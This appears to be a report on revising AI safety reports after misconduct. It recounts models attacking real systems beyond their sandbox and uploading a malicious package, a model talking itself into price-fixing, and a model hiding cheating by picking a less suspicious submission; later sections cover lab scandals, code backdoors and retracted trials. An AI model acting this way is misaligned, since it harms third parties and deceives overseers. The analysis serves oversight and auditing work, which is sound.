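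Anthropic has replaced its July explanation for the attacks and now blames biased reasoning and recklessness. It defines recklessness as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. Its system cards had described milder cases of both. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic considers the attacks more severe than anything in those cards, but not a new kind of misalignment.

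The milder cases in the cards are still accurate records of what testers saw, but a reader can no longer assume that the worst behaviour in a card is close to the worst the model would do. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

Anthropic had also cautiously suggested in July that more advanced models might respond better when they reached real systems. Its later tests offer little support for this. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for the older Opus 4.7. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but scored best on a separate measure of biased reasoning. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact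 rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded the exercise was simulated.

### Testing the July explanation

Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". A better test is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

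The researchers took the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. They cut it off just before the model committed to this plan, edited the preceding output to include signs of a real system, and let the model continue. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays with the original output and 88% with the edited output. Yet in both conditions, it went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays.

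This result is strong evidence against the July explanation, but Mythos 5's beliefs are still relevant. When the researchers added a line stating that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model seems to have been willing to continue as long as there was some doubt about whether the host was on the public internet.

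The unreleased research model behaved more as the July account would predict. The researchers replayed its run from the point where it originally stopped and wrote the opening of its next reasoning themselves. The model stopped every time when the opening stated that the situation was real, and never when it stated that the internet was simulated. With Opus 4.7, the deciding factor was whether access seemed to be forbidden. Anthropic had offered one broad explanation for three incidents that turned out to have different causes.

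Another experiment suggested that the models carried on partly because they had already started. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### Evidence out of context

Anthropic also relied on the test described earlier, in which copies of Mythos 5 saw each output in isolation. The copies recognised a real system 79% of the time, compared with 1% in the original run. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was trying to decide whether the internet was real.

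The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, but nobody had asked the model during the original run. In 27% of cases, Mythos 5's reasoning didn't address the question. But in another 72%, it treated the output as part of the simulation, so most of the gap is a real disagreement.

Context can also be a legitimate reason to read evidence differently. The prompt included a false statement that the models had no internet access, and the copies received each output without that statement. A person given the same false assurance might also have explained away the first few signs of a real network. The result therefore shows that context changed the model's interpretation, but not how much of the change was unreasonable.

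Mythos 5's answers to questions asked at different points in the run reflect worse on it. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers. By its 250th action the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went online. Over this period the model was collecting more evidence that the internet was real. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

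### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down by examining its *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Another measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

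Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these, the autoencoder produced a description suggesting a real environment. The other tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, slightly more than the 8.2% in similar text.

This is weak evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions can be made up, and even accurate ones may have an innocent explanation. For example, it sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing while the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the tool may only have been describing the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

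If an auditor leaves them out, the revised account hardly changes, because the edited transcripts and the questions still contradict the July explanation. Leaving out the edited transcripts would weaken the account more, since they are the most direct evidence of what caused the behaviour. Anthropic says it generally has less confidence in replays than in written reasoning and direct answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. But comparing edited and unedited replays has the advantage that a grading model that is consistently too strict or too lenient will affect both sets in much the same way.

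### Recalculating scores

A developer revising a numerical score has to decide what the score should measure. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the developer excludes those 20 tasks.

None of these scores is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Leaving the tasks out assumes that they were about as hard as the others, but a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. If a safety report claims that a model is not capable of something dangerous, 70% is the cautious figure to use. If the claim holds at 50% but fails at 70%, the developer should remove the shortcuts and run those 20 tasks again.

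Cheating can also be hard to find. In one test of its ability to do AI research, Mythos Preview had several submissions that all scored unfairly well. According to Anthropic, the model chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. An auditor who re-checked only implausibly high scores could miss a case like this.

Faults in the test itself affect every model that took it. If 10 of 100 tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect model will score only 90%. If the developer corrects the key and retests only the newest model, that model will appear to have improved more than it did. The developer should regrade the older models' stored answers with the corrected key, or at least state that the old and new scores aren't comparable. The Anthropic system card for Mythos Preview has a section that updates previous models' scores. Readers of an older model's card may not think to look there, so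 a note on the older card would help.

A revised score may also undermine a decision that relied on the old one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without the environments that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. That version did slightly worse in the alignment evaluations of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found it much more usable. The original scores may have been accurate, but Anthropic had weak grounds for inferring that a small difference on those tests meant a small difference in behaviour elsewhere. An auditor should look for other decisions that relied on the same inference.

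### Duties to correct a report

Financial auditors have long had rules for what to do when they learn of something that might have changed a report they have already issued. In the United States, the rule for audits of listed companies is AS 2905, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It requires the auditor to find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts already existed at the date of the report. If the facts would have changed the report, and people who would care about them are still relying on it, the auditor has to act.

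If the company can work out the effect promptly, it should issue revised accounts and explain the change. If the next accounts are due soon, it may be able to make the revision in those. If the investigation will take a long time, it should tell the people known to be relying on the old accounts to stop, without waiting for the corrected figures. If the company refuses to cooperate, the auditor has to warn regulators and known users to stop relying on the audit report.

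The standard doesn't apply to AI safety reports, but its distinction between facts that existed when a report was published and events that happened later is useful. The exposed reasoning in Opus 4.6 was already a fact when Anthropic released that model, though nobody had noticed it, so the question is whether knowing about it would have changed the original report. If somebody invents a new way to misuse the model a year later, the report may be out of date, but it wasn't wrong when Anthropic wrote it.

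The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also commit to updating the report if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks, such as a serious incident involving the model or a similar model, or a development that casts doubt on the evaluations. The updated report must include a record of what changed and why.

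An attack that reveals a gap in a model's pre-release tests would seem a strong reason for an update under that wording, but words such as "reasonable" and "materially" leave the developer considerable discretion. The Code is also mainly about keeping the regulator informed, while AS 2905 covers everyone who may still be relying on the old report. A developer could update its report to the AI Office and leave customers or researchers with an outdated public version.

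### Correction, qualification or withdrawal

When the developer knows the right answer, it can correct the claim. Anthropic did this on 10 September, one day after publishing its revised account of the attacks. In that account, Anthropic had written that the malicious package stayed on PyPI for about 90 minutes and that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems. In fact, the package was up for less than an hour and the model had broken into one system. The July report had been more accurate on both points, so a revision needs checking as carefully as the original.

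If the evidence supports only a narrower claim than the one in the report, the developer can qualify the claim. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of training caught about 90% of the cheating methods in a test. Three days after publication, it clarified that the test had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. The 90% figure was still correct, but it didn't measure how well the whole system worked.

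It is easy to add a qualification to a safety report without changing the main conclusion, even when that conclusion ought to change. After each qualification, the developer should recheck the claims that depend on the qualified one. A report that began with five strong reasons for its conclusion may end up with five weak ones, even though no single change seemed important.

A developer needs to withdraw a claim when the remaining evidence doesn't support even a weaker version, or when nobody yet knows what the evidence supports. The withdrawal can be temporary. Anthropic's July classification was public for about six weeks before the company revised it. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it was conducting an in-depth analysis. Under the approach in AS 2905, a developer in that position could attach a notice to the original report as soon as it has serious doubts, and ask readers not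 to rely on the disputed claim until it finishes the analysis.

All the revisions described here followed faults or misbehaviour during tests. Nobody has shown that a saboteur altered the evidence behind a report, so it is reasonable to revise the affected claims one at a time. If a source had deliberately corrupted the evidence, it might have altered the evidence for claims that nobody had questioned. It would then be safer to withdraw every claim that depended on the source and reinstate each one only after checking it against independent evidence.

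## Case records of compromised staff, contributors and informants

In 2017, Massachusetts prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 drug cases because the same dishonest chemist had tested the evidence. This came close to withdrawing every claim that depended on the chemist's work. Software projects and intelligence agencies have also had to decide how much of one person's past work to re-check, and most of them initially chose to re-check too little.

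### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

Annie Dookhan joined the William A. Hinton State Laboratory Institute in Boston as a chemist in November 2003. Allegations about her work surfaced in June 2011, and the first investigation was narrow. In February 2012 the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2012), which ran the laboratory, told a district attorney that it was investigating a possible breach of protocol involving 90 samples. Dookhan resigned the next month.

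State police took over the laboratory that summer and investigated further. In August, Dookhan confessed to far more (*Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District*, Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2017). For two or three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them, and reported results for them all. She had contaminated some negative samples to make them test positive. She had also forged a colleague's initials and falsified reports on whether a testing machine was working. The possible scope grew from 90 samples to more than 40,000 cases, partly because she had reported results much faster than any other chemist there.

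Investigators couldn't identify the bad results, because Dookhan said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The state's highest court therefore stopped asking defendants to prove that she had mishandled their sample. If she had signed the certificate for a sample before the defendant pleaded guilty or went to trial, judges had to presume misconduct. Defendants who had pleaded guilty before she signed got no presumption, because the certificate couldn't have influenced their plea.

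The presumption settled only whether the evidence was tainted. To withdraw a guilty plea, a defendant still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial had they known about Dookhan. An auditor of AI work can likewise presume that everything from the source is bad, then ask separately which decisions relied on it.

Prosecutors did not produce lists of the people affected until May 2016, almost four years after Dookhan's confession. Court staff pulled every drug charge from 2003 to June 2011, and prosecutors picked out the cases in which she had tested evidence and which had ended in a conviction or a similar outcome. They counted 24,577 cases, while an analyst for the public defenders counted 24,391. Both sides thought the lists contained errors.

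The effort to notify the defendants went badly. Prosecutors sent about 21,000 letters in September 2016, and 5,767 came back undelivered. The envelopes carried the name of a claims company, which made them look like junk mail. According to an interpreter, the Spanish text used a word for vacating a building where it meant cancelling a conviction. By late October, defendants had filed only twenty motions. Prosecutors attributed the low number to a lack of interest, but the court attributed it to the letter.

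In January 2017 the court made dismissal the default. Prosecutors had 90 days to go through their lists, and to keep a conviction they had to certify that they could prove what the drug was without relying on Dookhan. They could do this with, for example, a new test, a positive police field test, or an admission the defendant had made before Dookhan signed the certificate. Prosecutors gave up more than 21,500 of slightly fewer than 22,000 cases, according to the court's *First Report of the Special Master* (2017). The official total in *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) was 21,587.

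The court's rule gave the defendants relief, but nobody found out how many of the 21,587 results behind these dismissals were false. Nearly all the defendants had already served their sentences, and an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found that about 62% of the convictions were for possession alone. Prosecutors therefore had little reason to pay for new evidence.

### Sonja Farak and her colleagues' samples

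Dookhan's signature was a reasonable guide to which samples she had tested. Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's smaller drug laboratory in Amherst, stole drugs from samples and also tampered with samples that other chemists tested, so a search for her signature would have missed some of the samples she compromised.

On 17 January 2013, the laboratory's evidence officer noticed that two of Farak's samples were missing. The next morning, her supervisor found their cut-open packaging at her work station. The Attorney General's office assumed that she had been stealing for about six months. An inventory at the time of her arrest found only four samples missing, and an inventory four months earlier had found none. But Farak often replaced what she took with soap, candle wax or baking soda, so counting the samples couldn't reveal most of the thefts.

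In Farak's car, police found case papers going back to 2008 and therapy records in which she had admitted to stealing from samples. When an investigator brought the lead prosecutor two cases in which samples had changed after Farak tested them, the prosecutor replied, "Please don't let this get more complicated than we thought." Two prosecutors then withheld the therapy records from defendants who were challenging their convictions, and a judge, relying on what the prosecutors' office told him, concluded that the misconduct had begun in July 2012. A defence lawyer, Luke Ryan, found the records in October 2014.

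Even then, the scope of the case grew slowly. In 2015 the state's highest court knew of eight cases of tampering and declined to treat the problem as systemic, but it called the investigation "cursory at best" and asked for a proper one. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office then had Farak testify before a grand jury and reviewed more than 4,700 emails. Its *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* (2016) found that she had started taking drugs from the laboratory soon after she arrived in Amherst in August 2004.

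In 2018 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court drew the boundary in three parts, each based on a different kind of misconduct:

| What Farak had done | Convictions dismissed |
|---|---|
| Signed certificates, often while under the influence of drugs | All those with her signature, from 2004 to 2013 |
| Stolen from the laboratory's methamphetamine standard and later watered it down | All methamphetamine convictions from her time in Amherst, whoever signed |
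| Tampered with police samples and the computer inventory | All those based on tests at the laboratory from January 2009, whoever signed |

A standard is a known quantity of a drug that chemists need for testing. The laboratory's chemists all shared the standard, much as several teams at a developer might share a reference set for checking graders. Damage to the standard could therefore affect the results of tests that Farak had not worked on.

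The court also had to decide when the tampering with colleagues' samples began. Farak said it was the summer of 2012, and the Attorney General's office proposed a boundary close to that date. But she had described three of those samples in detail, including the weight and the police department, and investigators couldn't match any of them to the laboratory's database. The court didn't trust her date and chose the start of 2009, when she had almost used up the methamphetamine standard and was looking for other drugs. It refused to dismiss all cases back to 2004, because the only misconduct it knew of before 2009 was her theft from that standard.

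The two extra categories greatly increased the number of dismissals. Musgrave's *Farak documents* reports that in April 2018, when prosecutors had agreed to drop only cases that Farak had signed, defence groups put the total at about 11,000 convictions in 7,700 cases. Later headlines collected in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Press coverage of Committee for Public Counsel Services v. Attorney General* put it at more than 24,000 convictions. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the dismissed convictions were in cases Farak had not signed.

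The narrow first investigation probably raised the final cost. The court dismissed the cases outright, partly because prosecutors had hidden evidence. It had refused to do the same for Dookhan's cases. In WBUR's *SJC approves disbarment of prosecutor for handling of drug lab case* (2023), the chief counsel for the state's public defenders said that the scandal had cost taxpayers millions of dollars and that work was continuing years later.

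### When there was still a sample to test

The mass dismissal of cases did not settle how accurate the laboratories' results had been. The state's Inspector General partly answered this question for the Hinton laboratory. After a 15-month investigation, the office had concluded that Dookhan was the only dishonest chemist there, although supervision was poor. It had also found that the laboratory sometimes tested a sample several times, got inconsistent results, and reported only the last one to the court. Every chemist was involved in this practice, which could have innocent causes, such as a solution that was too weak. The office decided to have an outside laboratory retest such samples.

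The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016) describes how 3,980 candidates shrank to 609:

| Step | Samples |
|---|---|
| Flagged for inconsistent results | 3,980 |
| A handheld device agreed with the original result | −739 |
| Destroyed, already retested or otherwise unavailable | −1,029 |
| Residues that the first test might have used up | −679 |
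| No conviction or other adverse outcome | −841 |
| Steroids flagged by mistake | −47 |
| Too degraded, or outside the new laboratory's abilities | −38 |
| Sent to the new laboratory by mistake | +2 |
| Retested | 609 |

Police had destroyed some of the unavailable samples under routine court orders before the state police began to investigate Dookhan. Poor records made some of the others impossible to find. The office left out the residues, which were mostly traces on needles, spoons and wrappers, because finding no drug in one might only mean that the first chemist had used it all.

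The new laboratory found the same drug in 551 samples. In another 34 it found the same drug plus others, which was unsurprising because its methods were more sensitive. In 6, only one of its two methods confirmed the drug. It found a different drug in 7 and no illegal drug in 11, so its results contradicted the original certificates for 18 samples, or about 3%. A few of these may not have been testing errors. In one case, the machine had twice identified oxymorphone and somebody had apparently typed "oxycodone" on the certificate. At least two of the 11 samples with no illegal drug were a residue or possibly degraded.

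The Inspector General concluded that testing errors were not widespread. That seems fair for the samples the office retested, but the 3% figure does not estimate Dookhan's error rate. The samples came from all the chemists, and the selection left out any sample that the laboratory had tested once and got wrong.

The list of candidates was also incomplete at first. After the Inspector General published an initial report in 2014, the firm that had searched the laboratory's records found that it had missed some reports because they were scanned from paper. These added 633 samples to the 3,347 already flagged, which means the original search had missed about one candidate in six.

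The retesting also showed that the laboratory had been certifying two substances as illegal when neither was illegal under Massachusetts law. The error was legal rather than chemical, so a second chemist who identified the same substances would have missed it. Similarly, an auditor who regrades old transcripts with the original instructions could miss errors in the instructions themselves.

A retest is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the sample. If Dookhan added a drug to a stored sample to make it positive, a retest would also be positive, and her false certificate would appear correct. If Farak replaced cocaine with baking soda after another chemist had correctly identified the drug, a retest would make that chemist look wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know who could alter the stored material between the two tests.

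### The FBI's hair comparisons

Sometimes a whole team has been taught a faulty way of working. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how strongly the results implicated the defendant. In 2012, after DNA tests helped free several people convicted partly on such evidence, the US Justice Department began a review. It identified nearly 3,000 cases in which an FBI examiner had submitted a report or might have testified.

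The reviewers read the transcripts to see whether examiners had claimed more than the science supported. By April 2015 they had gone through over 500 cases, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony was used against the defendant, and in 257 of those (96%) it contained erroneous statements. Errors were found in 33 of 35 cases that had ended in a death sentence, and some of those defendants had already been executed.

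The 96% figure measures how often examiners overstated their testimony, not how often the hair came from somebody else. An examiner can exaggerate the strength of a match that happens to be right. Finding out where a hair came from requires a DNA test, which is possible only if the hair still exists. When a defendant had pleaded guilty, there was usually no testimony to read, so the reviewers had only the original laboratory report.

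Of the 28 FBI hair examiners, 26 had made errors in testimony or reports, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). Looking only for a few bad examiners would therefore have been a mistake. The problem had also spread outside the FBI. The Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015) reports that FBI examiners had trained between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts in the same techniques. A review of the FBI examiners' cases would not cover those analysts' own work. A developer would leave a similar gap if it re-checked one grading model's scores but did not re-check newer graders trained on those scores.

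### Code from distrusted contributors

Source code is easier to re-check than drugs because reading it doesn't use it up, and version histories record who submitted each change. Thousands of people develop the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in public. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota published a paper about an experiment in which they had submitted deliberately faulty patches to the kernel under false names to see whether reviewers would notice. In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the university, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing.

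Those later patches seem to have been poor work, but submitted in good faith. By then, though, the maintainers no longer trusted any of the university's contributions, and the project's Technical Advisory Board set out to review them all. The review covered all known earlier commits (accepted changes to the code) by the paper's authors, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*.

Reviewers re-checked 435 commits. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that they judged 349 to be correct and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing. Later changes had already repaired another 25. Most of the remaining 22 no longer mattered or fell outside the period of concern. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers took part and that Kroah-Hartman reverted 37 patches. Where a reverted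 patch was meant to fix a real bug, developers wrote a correct fix so the bug wouldn't come back.

The 39 bad commits from the University of Minnesota were probably ordinary mistakes, not sabotage. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports the board's finding that reviewers had caught or ignored all the incorrect patches from the experiment. To know whether the university had made more mistakes than other contributors, the reviewers would have had to re-read a similar set of commits from someone else just as closely. Auditors of a compromised AI source would need to make the same comparison before blaming the source for every error they find.

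The review missed at least one set of patches. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the findings comprehensive except for one email address. A visiting student had used a personal account to send four patches, so a search for the university's known contributors didn't find them. A model may likewise work under several service accounts, so an auditor would need a full list of them before searching the records.

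In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund investigated why remote logins on his computer had become slightly slower, and found a backdoor hidden in two recent releases of xz Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux systems. A co-maintainer known as Jia Tan had planted it after contributing useful work for more than two years.

Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, then had to review his former partner's changes. In one sabotaged build file, a stray full stop had disabled a security feature. Reviewing the public code history was necessary but couldn't have exposed the whole attack, because part of the malicious code was disguised as test data and the script that activated it was only in the packages that users downloaded. A reviewer had to compare those packages with the public code to find the script. An AI developer would likewise need to check the container or dataset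 that a training run actually used, as well as the code that was supposed to produce it.

### Informants whose reports kept circulating

Intelligence agencies face a harder version of the problem, because a hostile service may deliberately mix true and false information. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and betrayed many of the agency's sources. Moscow could then use some of the CIA's supposed spies to feed the United States information it had chosen. After the FBI arrested Ames in 1994, the CIA's damage assessment had to examine the information the agency had received as well as the secrets it had lost.

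The assessment found that CIA staff had passed on reports from sources they knew or suspected to be under Moscow's control. Some of these reports reached the most senior US officials with no warning about their sources. John Deutch, the agency's director, made this public in 1995.

Throwing out all such reports would not have undone the damage, because officials had already made decisions based on them. Some of the reports were also probably accurate, since a service that wants its agents to be believed will often let them pass on true information. It was more useful for a review to identify which decisions had depended on reports that nobody else could confirm.

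A clear warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued a fabrication notice about an Iraqi defector, formally warning that he had made things up. He had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The presidential commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in 2005 that the agency had never recalled his original reports. His claims appeared in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used them in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations.

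The agency had re-checked the source and reached the right conclusion, but analysts could still find and use his old reports without seeing the notice. Researchers who cite retracted papers often haven't seen the retraction notice either. If a developer decides a grader was compromised and tells only current staff, someone who opens an old spreadsheet a year later may not know. The developer should therefore put a warning on every score the grader produced and every summary that uses those scores.

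### The ByteDance intern

The closest known case inside an AI company is also the least documented. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said online reports had greatly exaggerated the damage, and that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected.

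ByteDance may be right about the damage, but it didn't explain in its statement how it had checked. Outsiders would need to know which training runs the intern could reach, whether any code or checkpoint from the project had gone into other models, and how staff had established that the rest was sound. Without those details, the case is evidence that a company believed an insider had tampered with its training, but not of how well a re-check works.

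### Everything the person touched, or only the suspect items

These cases involve two basic rules for setting the scope. An auditor can re-check everything the person touched, or only the items that look suspicious or that the person has admitted to corrupting. The second rule is much cheaper:

| Source | Suspect items known early on | Eventual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Dookhan | 90 samples | Over 40,000 cases |
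| Farak | Eight cases of tampering | Over 24,000 convictions |
| University of Minnesota | Five patches from the experiment | 435 commits |

Only the Linux review gives a usable count of the errors that each rule would have left in place. If the reviewers had looked only at patches from the experiment, they would have had almost nothing to review, and all 39 live faults would have stayed in the kernel. They read 435 commits to find those faults, about 11 per fault, which seems worth the effort for software that runs on so many computers.

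The wide rule still left some errors behind. The reviewers missed the four patches from the student's personal account, though these may have been fine. They presumably also misjudged some of the commits they read. Nobody measured how often, but if the 39 live faults they found were 70% of the total, about 17 remained.

Re-checking only suspect items works when a fault leaves a visible sign or the source can reliably say what it did. Dookhan couldn't remember which tests she had faked, and Farak's account didn't match the database. The first estimate in both cases was also far too low. Well-known scandals may exaggerate this pattern, because cases where the first estimate was right attract little attention. Even so, a developer shouldn't limit its audit to the first known incidents.

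Farak's case suggests that reviewing "everything the person touched" can be too narrow if that means only what the person signed. Farak signed her own tests, but she also tampered with other people's. The court had to consider what she could reach, which was nearly everything because the laboratory was small and the samples were unlocked. For a model or a contractor, the equivalent is everything they had permission to change, except what they left alone according to logs they couldn't alter.

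An audit can re-check a wide range of work without discarding all of it. If the Linux developers had removed all 435 commits, they would have lost 349 correct ones, many of which fixed bugs. They could keep the good ones because a skilled reader can judge a patch on its merits. Massachusetts couldn't re-examine most of Dookhan's cases at a reasonable cost, so it discarded nearly all the cases it had listed. A developer can review evaluation code as the Linux developers reviewed patches, but faces the same problem as Massachusetts with training data that might carry a hidden trait.

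Discarding the convictions also caused relatively little disruption for the prosecutors, since most of the sentences were over. A developer that withdraws the safety case for a model in daily use may have to restrict the model or take it offline. This gives the developer an incentive to keep the audit's scope small, as the Attorney General's office did with Farak, so it seems wise to let someone outside the affected team set the scope.

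When the list is long, the auditor can start with the cases where harm is continuing. By December 2012, a Massachusetts task force had identified roughly 10,000 people to notify first, such as those in custody, awaiting trial, or on probation or parole. It later completed the full list of about 40,000 cases. A developer could similarly review the evidence that supports models now in use before the evidence for retired ones.

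### Where the comparison with a model fails

Dookhan took years to accumulate 40,000 cases, but a labelling model could produce that many labels in hours. In the Linux review, more than 80 developers split the work of re-reading 435 commits, about five each. A heavily used coding model could write 435 changes in a day. People can therefore realistically re-read everything a human contributor produced, but rarely everything a model produced. Otherwise, an AI developer would have to rely on automated checks, or discard the work and redo it with a trusted model.

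Unlike a person, a model can also work for every team in a company at once, because it can be copied. The judge in Farak's case saw no reason to doubt the other Amherst chemists' own analyses, because their only link to her misconduct was that she had access to their samples. Copies of a compromised model, however, are likely to share its fault, so an auditor who found one would have to include the work of all the others from the start.

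The developer does have one large advantage, because it can run the model again. Investigators could not go back and watch how Dookhan handled a particular sample in 2009. If a developer has kept the model and its inputs, it can put the same questions to the model thousands of times, vary them, and map where the labels go wrong. The inputs don't degrade or get used up. These tests might show that the fault is confined to one subject, which would make a narrow scope defensible.

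The re-run has to match the original conditions, including the exact checkpoint, instructions and tools. Even then, the model may give a different answer by chance, so the developer learns how often it makes a mistake but, without the original output, can't be sure what it did on a particular day. A model trying to deceive might also behave well if it could tell it was under investigation. Farak's testimony was unreliable for a similar reason, and the court checked it against the laboratory's records before deciding how much to believe.

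## Studies of continued reliance on retracted research and datasets

Auditors can correctly judge a source unreliable and still fail to stop people from using its work, as happened with the Iraqi defector's reports. Researchers have measured this problem in medicine and machine learning, where papers usually cite the work they use. In medicine, they have also recalculated thousands of results without the unreliable work, which shows how leave-out analysis performs in practice.

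### Recalculating medical reviews

A systematic review gathers the trials that bear on a medical question. Many reviews combine the results in a *meta-analysis*, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. If a journal later retracts one of the trials, the average still depends partly on that trial's results.

In a study called VITALITY, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced and removed retracted trials as follows:

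1. They searched Retraction Watch, a database of retractions, and identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans.
2. They used Google Scholar and Scopus to look up everything that cited those trials, which produced 82,398 citations.
3. They picked out the reviews that had put a retracted trial's numbers into a meta-analysis, and ignored those that only mentioned the trial. This left 847 reviews containing 4,095 meta-analyses that compared two treatments.
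4. Two groups separately copied out the data, and the researchers repeated each original calculation. They reproduced the published result in 3,902 cases.
5. They deleted the retracted trials from those 3,902 meta-analyses and calculated again by the same method.

Without the fourth step, a copying error could have looked like an effect of the retraction. The researchers had to drop the other 193 meta-analyses, often because the reviews had reported their data incompletely.

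| Change after removing the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect changed direction | 392 | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 866 | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 218 | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 659 | 15.7% |

The adjusted shares allow for some trials and reviews accounting for many meta-analyses. About four in five meta-analyses kept their direction and significance. In the typical meta-analysis, one in six trials had been retracted. Small meta-analyses were more likely to change, and the odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with twenty or more.

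The 218 cases in which both direction and significance changed appear to include meta-analyses that had no trials left. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, so most of the 218 may have lost all their evidence, and relatively few may have reversed. An auditor would correct a reversed result but withdraw one with no evidence left.

A change in the result also doesn't prove that the retracted trial was wrong. Removing any trial leaves less data, which alone can make a significant result insignificant. Results changed about as often when the journal had retracted a trial for reasons other than its data (16.0% for significance) as when the data were the problem (15.7%). It would be useful to compare how often results change after removing sound trials of similar size.

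### From reviews to treatment guidelines

Xu and colleagues then searched for guidelines that had used the 68 reviews containing the 218 most affected meta-analyses. They found 157 guideline documents, most from academic associations. A guideline can cite a review without using the part that changed, so the changes may not affect all 157.

One of their examples concerns droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. A 2006 review pooled 19 trials and found nausea 36% more common with droperidol. After the researchers removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and these showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use this comparison. It did call the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", partly on the basis of such reviews. All eight trials behind the review's figure for dizziness with droperidol had been retracted. The guideline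 also referred to much other clinical data, so its statement about safety may still be right.

The study's headline estimate, that one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, covers only the 312 trials that were included in a meta-analysis. The search found no meta-analyses that included the other 1,018 trials, which make up more than three-quarters of the total.

Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used, so a check before publication could have caught the problem. The other 523 appeared before any of their trials had been retracted. Half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial's publication, and a quarter took over seven years. Finished reviews therefore need to be rechecked, but *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected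 after a retraction. One correction may not be enough either. Cochrane, which regularly updates its reviews, dropped retracted trials from new versions of some reviews, but journals later retracted other trials in them.

### Joachim Boldt's seven trials

Removing a small amount of data can matter a great deal when the result is close to a threshold. Hydroxyethyl starch is a fluid that doctors gave to critically ill patients to restore their blood volume. The anaesthetist Joachim Boldt was one of the researchers who tested it, and journals later retracted many of his papers for misconduct.

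*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids, including seven that Boldt had run.

| | With Boldt's trials | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Trials reporting deaths | 35 | 28 |
| Patients | 10,880 | 10,290 |
| Effect on deaths | 7% more with starch, at the edge of statistical significance | A larger, clearly significant increase |

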